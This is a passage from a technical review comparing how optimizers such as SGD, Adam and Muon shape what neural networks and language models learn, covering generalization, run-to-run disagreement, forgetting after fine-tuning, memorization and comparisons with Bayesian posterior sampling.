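| CIFAR10, error | 7.65% | 7.74% | 9.60% | 9.78% |
| *War and Peace*, loss | 1.212 | 1.218 | 1.214 | 1.229 |
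| First parser, F1 score (higher is better) | 91.24 | 91.16 | not run | 91.11 |
| Second parser, perplexity (lower is better) | 5.09 | 5.13 | 5.28 | 5.35 |

SGD did best on every task, but by very different margins. On CIFAR10, its lead over Adam was about ten times the typical variation between runs. On the first parser, its lead was only slightly larger than that variation.

The CIFAR10 gap is weak evidence about implicit bias because Adam also ended with a higher training error, so the gap may only reflect a poorer fit to the training data. The second parser is more informative because Adam fitted the training data better than most of the other optimizers did, yet had the worst perplexity on held-out sentences.

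### The dispute over tuning

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* attributes these gaps to the settings that Wilson and colleagues did not tune, including Adam's stabilizing constant ε. A large enough ε makes Adam behave like SGD with momentum, so a thorough search over Adam's settings should do at least as well as SGD with momentum. For example, suppose the gradients of two weights have typical sizes of 1 and 0.001. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of η, Adam moves both weights by about η. With ε = 1,000 and a learning rate of 1,000η, it moves them by about 0.999η and 0.001η, almost in proportion to their gradients.

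The paper tests this argument with Wilson and colleagues' own code for CIFAR10. Tuning only the initial learning rate reproduced the gap, and also tuning momentum and ε removed it. But the final search range for Adam's ε was 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. Gradients are tiny compared with these values, so this version of Adam behaved like SGD with momentum, and the equal test error provides no evidence about Adam with its usual settings.

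Another experiment avoided this problem by keeping Adam's other settings at the values Wilson and colleagues had used and tuning only the learning rate and its decay schedule. All the optimizers then reached the same test error, within the uncertainty. For this classifier, the learning rate schedule seems to explain the original gap.

More tuning can reverse the ranking of optimizers. On *War and Peace*, with a different network, SGD was slightly ahead of Adam when only a constant learning rate was tuned. With full tuning, Adam did best and plain SGD did worst.

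None of this shows that the optimizers learn the same function. The argument about imitation concerns the best score a search can reach on the measure it optimizes. A search for the lowest validation error ranks two networks equally if their error is the same, even if they get different examples wrong or treat other kinds of input differently.

Small gaps in test accuracy can also be due to chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a CIFAR10 classifier that averaged 94.4% accuracy but exceeded 95% with some random seeds. Those seeds were no better than the others on new images from the same source. A half-point difference between one SGD run and one Adam run is therefore weak evidence that either optimizer generalizes better.

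### Batch size, data and architecture

*Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) compares SGD, Adam, Adafactor, Lion and Sophia on language models across a range of sizes and settings. All except SGD performed about equally well, both at their best settings and when the settings were somewhat off. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, also matched Adam.

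In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) found that SGD's disadvantage relative to Adam depends on the batch size. They trained networks on web text, photographs, human DNA and molecules, tuning the learning rate and momentum separately for each batch size and keeping the total number of training examples fixed. In most cases, SGD reached a lower final training loss than Adam with small batches and a higher one with large batches. The batch size above which Adam did better was much larger for photographs than for text.

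Larger batches may help sign descent more than SGD partly because they make the sign of the gradient more reliable. Suppose the gradient for one weight averages 0.1, and individual examples vary around this with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. With one example per batch, the gradient has the right sign 54% of the time, so sign descent with learning rate η moves the weight by an average of 0.08η in the right direction. With 16 examples, the sign is right 66% of the time and the average movement is 0.31η. SGD moves the weight by an average of 0.1η in both cases. Increasing the batch size further helps sign descent until the sign is almost always right.

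There were exceptions. Adam did better on DNA even with one example per batch, and SGD did better with ResNet-50, an image classifier, even with 65,536 per batch.

Zhang and colleagues explain these patterns with upper bounds on how fast two simpler methods converge, using sign descent in place of Adam and SGD with steps of fixed length in place of SGD. In a model where each of d weights has its own curvature, which method has the better bound depends on the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one. If this ratio is above about $d^{1/3}$, which is 10 for 1,000 weights, SGD has the better bound at every batch size. If it is lower, sign descent has the better bound either at every batch size or beyond a certain one. The bounds may not be tight, and they use different measures of convergence for the two methods. They show how all three patterns could arise, but not where the crossover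 lies for a particular network.

The architecture also matters. Zhang and colleagues changed ResNet-50 step by step into something close to ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows from transformers. They trained each version for one pass through 13 million photographs with a batch size of 1,024.

| Network | Adam's training loss | SGD's training loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.13 | 5.34 |
| with layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 7.73 | 7.16 |
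| and GELU units, a smooth version of ReLU | 6.28 | 6.31 |
| and convolutions that treat each channel separately | 6.07 | 6.79 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.96 | 6.88 |

SGD clearly led on the original network and Adam clearly led on the last two, although the data and batch size were the same throughout.

In a small language model, much of Adam's advantage over SGD came from a few layers. With a batch size of 1,024, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's. Using Adam only for the output layer removed 69% of this gap. Also using it for the embeddings and normalization layers removed 88%, while SGD trained the rest of the network.

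These results mostly concern how well each optimizer fits the data in limited time. The gap in loss was large when a language model saw each piece of text once. It almost disappeared when the model saw a small collection of stories 80 times, because both optimizers brought the loss close to zero. A difference in behaviour after a single pass may therefore only mean that one optimizer fit the data better. Implicit bias is easier to study after many passes, when the losses are nearly equal.

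### How far two accurate classifiers can disagree

Suppose two classifiers each label 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, so each makes 500 mistakes. They agree on every image if they make the same mistakes, and disagree on 1,000 images, or 10%, if they never make a mistake on the same image. In general, the disagreement rate lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum. For the SGD and Adam networks that Wilson and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, the disagreement rate could be from 2.1% to 17.4%.

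Even two networks trained with the same optimizer disagree a good deal. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues used SGD with momentum to train pairs of image classifiers on the same data, changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples. The disagreement rate was typically 77% to 100% of the test error, so two networks with 5% error would disagree on about 4% to 5% of test images. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that predictions change between runs even on images that a network had classified correctly, though less often than on those it had misclassified.

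Jiang and colleagues prove that if the runs are well calibrated as a group, the average disagreement between two runs equals the average error of a single run. Well calibrated means, for example, that among images that 80% of runs label "cat", 80% are cats. If the other 20% of runs label these images "dog", and the images that aren't cats are dogs, two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A single run is wrong if it labels a dog "cat" (probability 0.8 × 0.2) or a cat "dog" (probability 0.2 × 0.8), which also adds up to 0.32.

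*Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) finds that the equality does not quite hold for some training procedures. The study includes networks that make errors on their training data.

This baseline limits what a comparison of optimizers can show. If an SGD network and an Adam network each have 5% error and disagree on 5% of images, changing the optimizer has had no more effect than changing the seed. Two networks with 5% error can disagree on at most 10% of images, so changing the optimizer can produce at most about two and a half times as much disagreement as changing the seed.

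### Measurements across optimizers

Few studies check whether the predictions of networks trained with different optimizers differ more than those from repeated runs of the same optimizer. The forecasting study by Cortesi and colleagues is the most thorough. In one comparison, fully connected networks trained with SGD and Adam from the same starting weights and on the same batches had typical errors that differed by 0.00002, but their forecasts were 0.059 apart. The optimizer had no clear effect on LSTMs trained with different seeds, where the distance between SGD and Adam forecasts fell between the distance for repeated SGD runs and the distance for repeated Adam runs.

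Some of these differences may come from the learning rate rather than the update rule. Cortesi and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold and continued training a fully connected network with SGD. The loss kept falling, and its largest curvature rose from about 29 to 85. In a run that kept the old learning rate, the curvature stayed about the same. The original network had therefore not settled at a minimum, and its learning rate had kept it out of more sharply curved regions.

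Evidence for image classifiers is less direct. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared decision regions, the parts of the input space that a network assigns to each label. They chose three CIFAR10 images at random, took 2,500 points from the plane through them, and calculated the share of points that two networks labelled the same way. They averaged this share over 500 planes and several pairs of runs.

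| Network | Agreement between runs: Adam, SGD | Test accuracy: Adam, SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8%, 83.7% | 93.0%, 95.3% |
| VGG | 81.2%, 80.9% | 92.9%, 93.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8%, 66.5% | 82.2%, 82.0% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6%, 75.1% | 70.9%, 75.5% |

Networks agree less often on points in these planes than on real photographs. Two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3% test accuracy must agree on at least 90.6% of test images, but this minimum doesn't apply to the planes, where most points are blends of three images.

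Somepalli and colleagues conclude that SGD gives more reproducible decision regions than Adam, but their figures show this for only two of the four networks. SGD's accuracy was also more than two percentage points higher on those two, so the difference in reproducibility may reflect accuracy. SGD gave the highest agreement on all four networks when combined with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss.

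These scores compare Adam runs only with other Adam runs, and SGD runs only with other SGD runs. In the notation of Cortesi and colleagues, they measure $W_A$ and $W_B$ but not $C_{AB}$. They therefore can't distinguish between optimizers that give different but highly reproducible regions and optimizers that give the same regions with different amounts of scatter.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how much a geometric score, calculated from pairs of handwritten digits with the same label, varies across seeds and across optimizers. For a fully connected network, the score's standard deviation was 0.07 points across five seeds and 1.64 points across SGD, Adam and RMSProp. For a convolutional network, the figures were 0.11 and 1.22 points. But all three optimizers used a learning rate of 0.001, so unequal tuning could account for the difference. Networks with the same score could also make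 different predictions.

Comparing hidden layers has been less useful. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) measures how similarly the layers of networks trained with Adam and SGD represent the same images, and concludes that these direct comparisons are hard to interpret.

### Accuracy on shifted data

Testing equally accurate networks on another kind of data can also show that they learned different functions. If one then scores 80% and the other 78%, they must disagree on at least 2% of the new inputs. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) did this with more than 20,000 models. They compared SGD, two forms of SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam on 12 combinations of data set and network. They tuned ε but kept it too small for Adam to turn into SGD with momentum.

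Accuracy on the original kind of data was similar for adaptive and non-adaptive optimizers. On shifted data, the best non-adaptive result beat the best adaptive one in 10 of the 12 cases. These are some of the results:

| Data set and shift | Best non-adaptive | Best adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (new style of picture) | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| DomainNet (new style of picture) | 62.2% | 58.5% |
| Backgrounds Challenge (swapped backgrounds) | 80.1% | 77.9% |
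| CivilComments (groups mentioned in comments) | 60.1% | 46.8% |
| Rotated MNIST (new angle) | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| Colored MNIST (reversed link between colour and label) | 40.6% | 89.3% |

The count of 10 out of 12 overstates the evidence. In four of the ten, the lead was less than one point, which could be due to the random seed. Naganuma and colleagues also chose the best models by their accuracy on the shifted data, which favors lucky runs. They usually compared three non-adaptive optimizers with only two adaptive ones.

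Their other comparison is more convincing. They grouped the models by accuracy on the original kind of data, then compared average accuracy on shifted data within each group. Among the most accurate models, SGD with momentum beat Adam in 11 of the 12 cases. Averaging reduces the effect of lucky runs, and the grouping rules out unequal accuracy as the explanation, but the models were not matched on training loss.

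The pattern reverses on Colored MNIST because colour predicts the label well in the training data but tends to indicate the wrong label in the test data. Naganuma and colleagues found that SGD learned to rely on colour and did worse than random guessing. They think adaptive methods did better because those methods memorized the training examples, including the wrong labels, and so failed to learn the misleading rule. This advantage did not hold for a larger network, ResNet-20, where SGD with momentum scored 33.5% and Adam 31.5%.

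The CivilComments result contradicts the experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, in which Adam was about 26 points more accurate than SGD on the worst group. Naganuma and colleagues report accuracy at the 10th percentile of groups instead of on the worst group. But they also searched widely over settings for every optimizer, while Vasudeva and colleagues tried only one learning rate for SGD. Adam's large lead is therefore poor evidence that networks trained with it generally rely less on spurious features in text.

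## Language models trained with different optimizers

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and the pretraining loss measures how well it predicts. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as solved mathematics problems. Two models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on these later tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) gave early evidence of this for models with the same architecture, especially when the loss was close to its minimum. In one comparison, models kept improving on later tasks after their pretraining loss had stopped falling. In another, models trained in the standard way did better on later tasks than models trained to the same loss with an adversarial procedure. Neither experiment compared two standard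 optimizers.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models of 6 million weights on English until each reached a loss of 3.2, then on Spanish until all reached the same Spanish loss. All the runs used AdamW and differed only in learning rate. Models forgot less English if the learning rate was high during English training and low during Spanish training. So even with a single optimizer, different settings can produce models that have the same loss but respond differently to further training.

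Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, changed the update rule itself. They trained two models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has about 123 million weights, on 8 billion tokens of web text. One used AdamW and the other Muon, both with a learning rate of 0.003. Before any fine-tuning, the models had these losses:

| Text | AdamW | Muon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages like those in pretraining | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
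| Instructions and answers (Alpaca) | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Programming tasks (Magicoder) | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |
| Mathematics problems (MetaMathQA) | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |

The gap is seven to nine times larger on the unfamiliar kinds of text than on web pages, so the models differ more than you would expect from their pretraining losses. But the table doesn't report variation between runs, and two models both trained with AdamW might also differ more on unfamiliar text than on web pages.

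### Differences inside the models

The weights of the two models differ in stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a stable rank of about 1.1, while one with two equal singular values has a stable rank of 2. The average stable rank across layers was 66 for the AdamW model and 115 for the Muon model. The higher value for Muon makes sense because its updates have nearly equal singular values. This difference alone doesn't show that the models compute different functions.

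Liu and colleagues also compared activations, the signals that pass between layers. In models trained with AdamW, the inputs to each layer were sparser, with a few large signals and most close to zero. They explain this with the norms behind the two update rules. If no weight in a layer exceeds c, no output of the layer can exceed c times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. If no singular value exceeds c, the length of the output vector cannot exceed c times the length of the input vector. They therefore expect sign-based methods like Adam to keep the sum of absolute values small, which favors sparse signals, and Muon to limit only the length. To check this, they built two more optimizers from other norms, and the inputs were again sparser when the norm involved the sum of absolute values. They made these comparisons after 4,000 steps, so the models may have differed in loss.

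Differences in weights could affect a model's behaviour when developers quantize it, which means rounding its weights to save memory. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* by rounding weights to 4 bits and measuring the change in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The perplexity of GPT-2 small rose by 4.0% after training with Muon, 3.6% with AdamW and 4.5% with SGD. For Pythia-70M, a smaller model, the increases were 11.0%, 11.1% and 14.5%. Muon and AdamW therefore show no consistent difference. Perplexity rose most with SGD, but the SGD models also had higher perplexity before rounding. The test may understate the optimizer's influence because all the runs started from publicly released weights and so shared most of their training.

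### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting its pretraining text, which researchers call forgetting. A higher learning rate often teaches the new task better but causes more forgetting, so comparing optimizers at only one learning rate can be misleading. Liu and colleagues tried four or five learning rates for each optimizer and evaluated the models at several points during fine-tuning. They then compared the best combinations of learning and forgetting that each optimizer achieved.

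On all three fine-tuning data sets, the model pretrained with AdamW and the model pretrained with Muon each forgot less when fine-tuned with the same optimizer as in pretraining, and performed as well or better on the new task. Liu and colleagues call this optimizer-model consistency. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics problems. AdamW again gave a better tradeoff between forgetting and new-task performance than Muon, but they had no Muon-pretrained model of suitable size for the reverse test.

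The proposed cause is that activations tend to be sparser after AdamW pretraining than after Muon pretraining. For example, the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have length 1, but the first is sparse and the second is dense. If fine-tuning changes each weight by at most c, it can change an output by at most c for the sparse input and 2c for the dense one. If it instead changes a layer by a matrix with singular values of at most c, the limit is c for both. Adam's updates should therefore do less damage to an AdamW-pretrained model than to a Muon-pretrained one.

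A theorem supports this explanation under strong simplifications. It assumes that forgetting is proportional to the average squared change in a layer's outputs on pretraining text, and that the fine-tuning loss falls linearly as the weights change. It also assumes that pretraining shapes the activations according to the optimizer's norm, an assumption Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be too strong. Their experiments don't establish that sparsity causes the difference in forgetting, because they never vary sparsity while keeping the optimizer fixed.

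Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found a similar pattern in how well models learn the new task. They pretrained two models of 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens and tuned them to similar scores on a collection of benchmarks. They then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia articles with each optimizer, at the best learning rate from a sweep. The table shows perplexity on held-out articles as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, averaged over three runs:

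| Pretrained with | Fine-tuned with Adam | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.710 | 0.719 |
| Muon | 0.739 | 0.716 |

The matching optimizer did better in both rows, but by only 1% and 3% of perplexity. The best learning rate was also lower after switching optimizers, which suggests that large updates do more harm when the optimizers differ.

Switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning did less harm when the updates were restricted. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of Llama-2-7B on mathematics, it solved 61.7% of test problems with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The two optimizers tied at 59.6% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to each matrix. Adam and Muon showed no clear difference on code or commonsense questions, even when every weight was fine-tuned.

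Geetika and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that models trained with Muon forget more only because they learn more. They compared optimizers at the same fine-tuning loss on four data sets. For GPT-2 small, the loss on the original kind of text rose by an average of 0.27 with Muon and 0.16 with AdamW. For Pythia-70M, the increases were 0.60 and 0.28. The gap between the optimizers depended heavily on the new data. After GPT-2 small learned Python code, the increases were 0.37 and 0.14, but after it learned music text they were 0.12 and 0.11.

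This test included no model pretrained from scratch with Muon, so it cannot show whether the forgetting came from switching optimizers or from a general tendency of Muon to forget. The starting models may also have differed before fine-tuning. Geetika and colleagues write that every run began from the same AdamW-pretrained model, but their results list a slightly different starting loss for each optimizer, such as 3.142 for AdamW and 3.144 for Muon.

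### Benchmark scores after switching

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, reach a different conclusion about switching. They pretrained models with 1.2 billion weights on 24 billion tokens. At each step, they chose at random between a Muon and an AdamW update, with the probability of choosing Muon set to one of seven values from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned each model with the same seven probabilities on Tulu-3, a broad mixture of instructions and answers. This gave 49 combinations, with three fine-tuning runs each. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rate and averaged the scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

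To isolate the effect of matching, they subtracted the average effect of each pretraining mixture and each fine-tuning mixture. Combinations with the same mixture in both stages then scored between 0.6 points below and 0.3 points above the score expected from these averages, which is about the same as the variation between runs. Using more Muon in fine-tuning generally raised the scores, regardless of the pretraining optimizer.

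They also trained the two unmixed versions on eight times as much text. Here are the average scores for AdamW and Muon alone:

| Pretraining tokens | Pretrained with | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion | AdamW | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| 24 billion | Muon | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| 193 billion | AdamW | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 193 billion | Muon | 24.7 | 27.6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can choose the fine-tuning optimizer largely independently of the pretraining optimizer. The results at 24 billion tokens support this, because fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW adds 1.4 points for one pretrained model and 1.8 for the other. At 193 billion tokens, however, it adds nothing for the AdamW-pretrained model and 2.9 points for the Muon-pretrained one. That difference is much larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs, which is at most 0.4 points.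 Switching optimizers could have hurt the AdamW-pretrained model enough to cancel Muon's usual advantage. But only the fine-tuning runs were repeated, so another pair of pretraining runs might give a different result.

The same study does find an effect on forgetting. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0004, the loss on pretraining text had risen by these amounts in the models pretrained on 24 billion tokens:

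| Pretrained with | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Muon | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Fine-tuning with Muon caused much more forgetting than fine-tuning with AdamW in the AdamW-pretrained model, but hardly any more in the Muon-pretrained one. A general tendency of Muon to cause forgetting therefore cannot explain the whole gap in the first row. Liu and colleagues would predict that the Muon-pretrained model forgets less when fine-tuned with Muon than with AdamW, but it did not. These figures come from a single learning rate and do not compare the models at equal fine-tuning loss, so they are weaker evidence on this point than the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

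Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Loss on pretraining text measures how well a model still predicts web pages, while the benchmarks test skills the model learns from the fine-tuning data. A model can therefore improve on the benchmarks even as its predictions of web pages get worse.

The fine-tuning data also seem to matter. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics alone, Adam beat Muon by 4.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the broad mixture, and Muon scored 52.3% on GSM8K to AdamW's 50.4%. Muon also led by 3 points on the average of six benchmarks. Both groups searched for a good learning rate. The pretrained model was the same, so the reversal must come from the fine-tuning data or procedure.

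Learning rates explain less of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues also continued pretraining on the original kind of text. Matching the optimizers seemed to help when all combinations shared a learning rate, but there was no clear pattern after the rate was tuned for each combination. The choice of optimizer in this stage changed the loss by less than 0.002. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates, as did Geetika and colleagues, so an untuned rate is unlikely to account for the extra forgetting both groups found.

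### Different weight changes with similar behaviour

The contrast between weights and behaviour is clearest in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues used it to train their own 1.2-billion-weight models and two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. They tuned the learning rate for each optimizer and repeated each run three times.

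The total change in the weights had an average stable rank between 359 and 656 with Muon, and between 5 and 19 with AdamW. Muon therefore spread its changes over many more directions than AdamW, which concentrated them in a few. Yet on one standard test, the smaller Qwen3 model solved 78.2% of problems after training with Muon and 77.8% after training with AdamW. The two optimizers' scores were also close in the other comparisons.

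Forgetting was small with both optimizers, and the differences between the optimizers were mostly within the variation between runs. The loss of the 1.2-billion-weight models on pretraining text rose by at most 0.04, compared with 0.36 or more after ordinary fine-tuning. The size of the change in a model's output probabilities predicted forgetting better than the size of the change in its weights. Models with equal scores may still behave differently, since they could solve different problems.

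### The amount of pretraining text

In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest comparison, with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million weights. For each optimizer, model size and amount of text, they took the pretrained model with the lowest loss, fine-tuned it at many learning rates, and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. They fine-tuned the Muon-pretrained models with both optimizers, so switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning cannot explain a poor result for Muon.

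Muon consistently reached the lower pretraining loss. With little pretraining text, it also gave the better combinations after fine-tuning, but AdamW overtook it as the amount of text grew. With fine-tuning on mathematics, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. The crossover point varied between fine-tuning data sets, but it fell with model size on all of them. Beyond that point, choosing the optimizer with the lower pretraining loss gives worse combinations after fine-tuning.

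Li and colleagues link the reversal to how well a model's scores, called logits, separate the correct next token from the wrong ones. They measure this by dividing the gap between the correct token's logit and the average wrong logit by the standard deviation of the wrong logits. Suppose the correct logit is 4. If the wrong logits are 1, 0 and −1, the ratio is 4.9. If they are 3, 0 and −3, the ratio is 1.6, and a small disturbance could lift the closest wrong token above the correct one. In their language models, Muon had the larger ratio when there was little pretraining text, and AdamW had the larger ratio when there was a lot.

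They also prove a version of this for a single matrix that stores pairs of random vectors, with GD in place of AdamW. After one step from zero, GD has a larger ratio than Muon if there are enough pairs relative to the matrix's size. As the number of pairs increases, GD's ratio rises toward 3π/8, or about 1.18, times Muon's. One step of GD on random pairs is very different from AdamW pretraining, so the measurements on language models are more relevant evidence.

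The results of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this account. Their models saw about 65 tokens per weight. When they used one optimizer for both stages, Muon gave clearly better combinations than AdamW on instructions and slightly better ones on code, but slightly worse ones on mathematics. The results of Zhao and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it. Their models had twice as many weights as the largest that Li and colleagues trained and saw 20 or 160 tokens per weight. The Muon-pretrained models still scored higher at both lengths, and they forgot less at 20 tokens per weight, where the study measured forgetting. The broader fine-tuning data or the single learning rate in the forgetting test might explain this, but neither group ran the other's test.

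### Rare facts and memorized text

The optimizer may also affect which parts of the training text a model learns best. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* tests this with questions about individuals, some of whom appear in the training data far more often than others.

In this 2025 paper, Muon matched Adam on common individuals and did much better on rare ones, while SGD did poorly on the rare ones. Most of the gain came from using Muon on the feed-forward layers and on the attention matrices that carry content between positions. Using it only on the matrices that determine where attention goes helped little. The paper did not compare the models at equal loss, and Muon also learned faster, so its lead could shrink with longer training.

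Liu and colleagues suspect that Muon's strength at memorizing is also a drawback, because a model that memorizes easily may do so before it learns general patterns. To test this, they divided 40 million tokens of web text into blocks and shuffled the tokens within about half of the blocks. A model can predict the shuffled text only by memorizing it, but it can also use grammar and meaning to predict the normal text. They trained GPT-2 on the mixture with each optimizer, then gave each trained model 128 tokens from the training text and checked whether it exactly reproduced the text that followed.

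| Measure | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token correct, normal text | 93.4% | 90.1% | 88.9% |
| Next token correct, shuffled text | 32.9% | 55.8% | 65.0% |
| Next 16 tokens correct, normal text | 40.8% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Next 16 tokens correct, shuffled text | 0.0% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Final training loss | 2.310 | 1.440 | 1.143 |

Muon did best on shuffled text and worst on normal text, and it began to memorize the shuffled text earlier in training. A better overall fit would not explain this, because it should have helped on both kinds of text. The ordering resembles the results on small networks, where SGD favored structure shared between examples and Muon learned strong and weak features together.

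The experiment is weaker evidence that Muon learns fewer general patterns. Both accuracy measures use text from the training set, so a high score on normal text may reflect memorization as well as knowledge of the language. The models' training losses also differ widely. Comparing the models on new text at equal training loss would show more directly whether the extra memorization makes a model learn fewer general patterns.

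## Sampling experiments that compare optimizers with the Bayesian posterior

If the Bayesian account is right, training should reach each function about as often as random sampling does. Mingard and colleagues tested this by estimating both frequencies for the same network and data.

### Counting functions

Their main experiment used MNIST, with even digits labeled 0 and odd digits labeled 1. Every run used the same 10,000 training images and the same 100 test images. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. To estimate the optimizer distribution, they trained this network between 10,000 and a million times, stopping each run after the first epoch (a complete pass through the data) that ended with no training errors. They discarded runs that never reached zero training errors, and counted how often each string of 100 predicted test labels appeared.

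Mingard and colleagues sampled the posterior using a Gaussian process, which describes the network in the limit of infinite width. Drawing random weights would not work, because almost no random network labels 10,000 images correctly. In the infinite-width limit, a random network's outputs on any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines their correlations. Fixing the outputs on the training images close to their labels leaves a Gaussian distribution over the outputs on the test images. They drew a million samples from this distribution and converted each output into a label by its sign.

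For example, suppose the outputs on one training image and one test image both have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If the training output is fixed at 1, the test output has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so it is positive in 98% of samples. With a correlation of 0.5, it is positive in 72%.

This calculation is exact for squared error but not for cross-entropy, where Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation that tends to underestimate probabilities. They corrected for this by multiplying all the estimates for a given task by a constant, which was 3.6 for MNIST and 115,000 for a network that classifies film reviews. The cross-entropy results therefore test whether the functions have the right relative probabilities, but are weak evidence about the absolute ones.

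### How closely SGD matches the posterior

With squared error, networks trained with SGD mislabelled an average of 1.88% of the test images, compared with 1.61% for samples from the posterior. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both distributions, and each one's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior.

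About one in 10²⁵ of the possible ways to label 100 images has three errors or fewer. SGD and random sampling both mostly produce labelings in this fraction, so the architecture and the data must account for much of the preference for accurate functions.

The close match between hundreds of separate functions is less informative than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that some images are far harder than others, and that errors on different images are nearly independent. If $p_i$ is the probability of mislabelling image i, the probability of a function is therefore roughly

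$$P(f)\approx\prod_{i\ \text{wrong}}p_i\prod_{i\ \text{right}}(1-p_i).$$

SGD and the posterior will thus give similar probabilities to most functions if their predictions agree on a few hard images. Probabilities that match within a factor of ten can also still differ considerably. Suppose one image is mislabeled in 30% of SGD runs and 10% of posterior samples, and predictions on all other images agree. Functions that get this image wrong are then three times as likely under SGD, and the others are 0.78 times as likely. On a scale that spans several powers of ten, every function would look like a close match, even though SGD's error rate on that image is three times the posterior's.

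The overlap was smaller on some other tasks. These are the results with squared error:

| Task | Optimizer | Posterior probability of shared functions | Optimizer probability of shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | SGD | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| Radar signals (Ionosphere) | Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| Film reviews | Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% |

The film review comparison used only 2,200 training runs, so some of the missing functions may not have come up. The amount of training data also matters. With 1,000 digits instead of 10,000, the functions in the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of the probability of the functions that AdaGrad found.

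Two methods can have similar error rates but assign quite different probabilities to individual functions. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, an idealized model of gradient descent with infinite width and infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the posterior, but it missed functions that held about a third of SGD's probability. *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks* (2024) reports that infinite-width Bayesian predictions generalized about as well as carefully tuned Adam, but such results are only limited evidence that the two methods favor the same functions.

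The Gaussian process is an approximation for a network of finite width, so Mingard and colleagues checked it on a task small enough to sample the posterior directly. The network took seven binary inputs, which gave 128 possible input strings, and 32 of these formed the training set. They drew random weights 10 billion times and kept the networks that labelled all 32 correctly. The probability of SGD finding each function again correlated with its posterior probability and was similar in size, although the most likely function was about twice as likely under SGD with cross-entropy loss as under the posterior. Direct sampling required target functions that random networks compute fairly often, so the check covers only those targets.

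### Differences between the adaptive optimizers

Mingard and colleagues then trained the MNIST network with four adaptive optimizers (Adam, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adadelta), using cross-entropy loss and a batch size of 128. In a second set of runs, they continued training for 64 epochs after the network had fitted the data.

| Optimizer | Test error at first fit | Test error after 64 more epochs |
|---|---|---|
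| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| AdaGrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| RMSProp | 1.02% | 1.01% |
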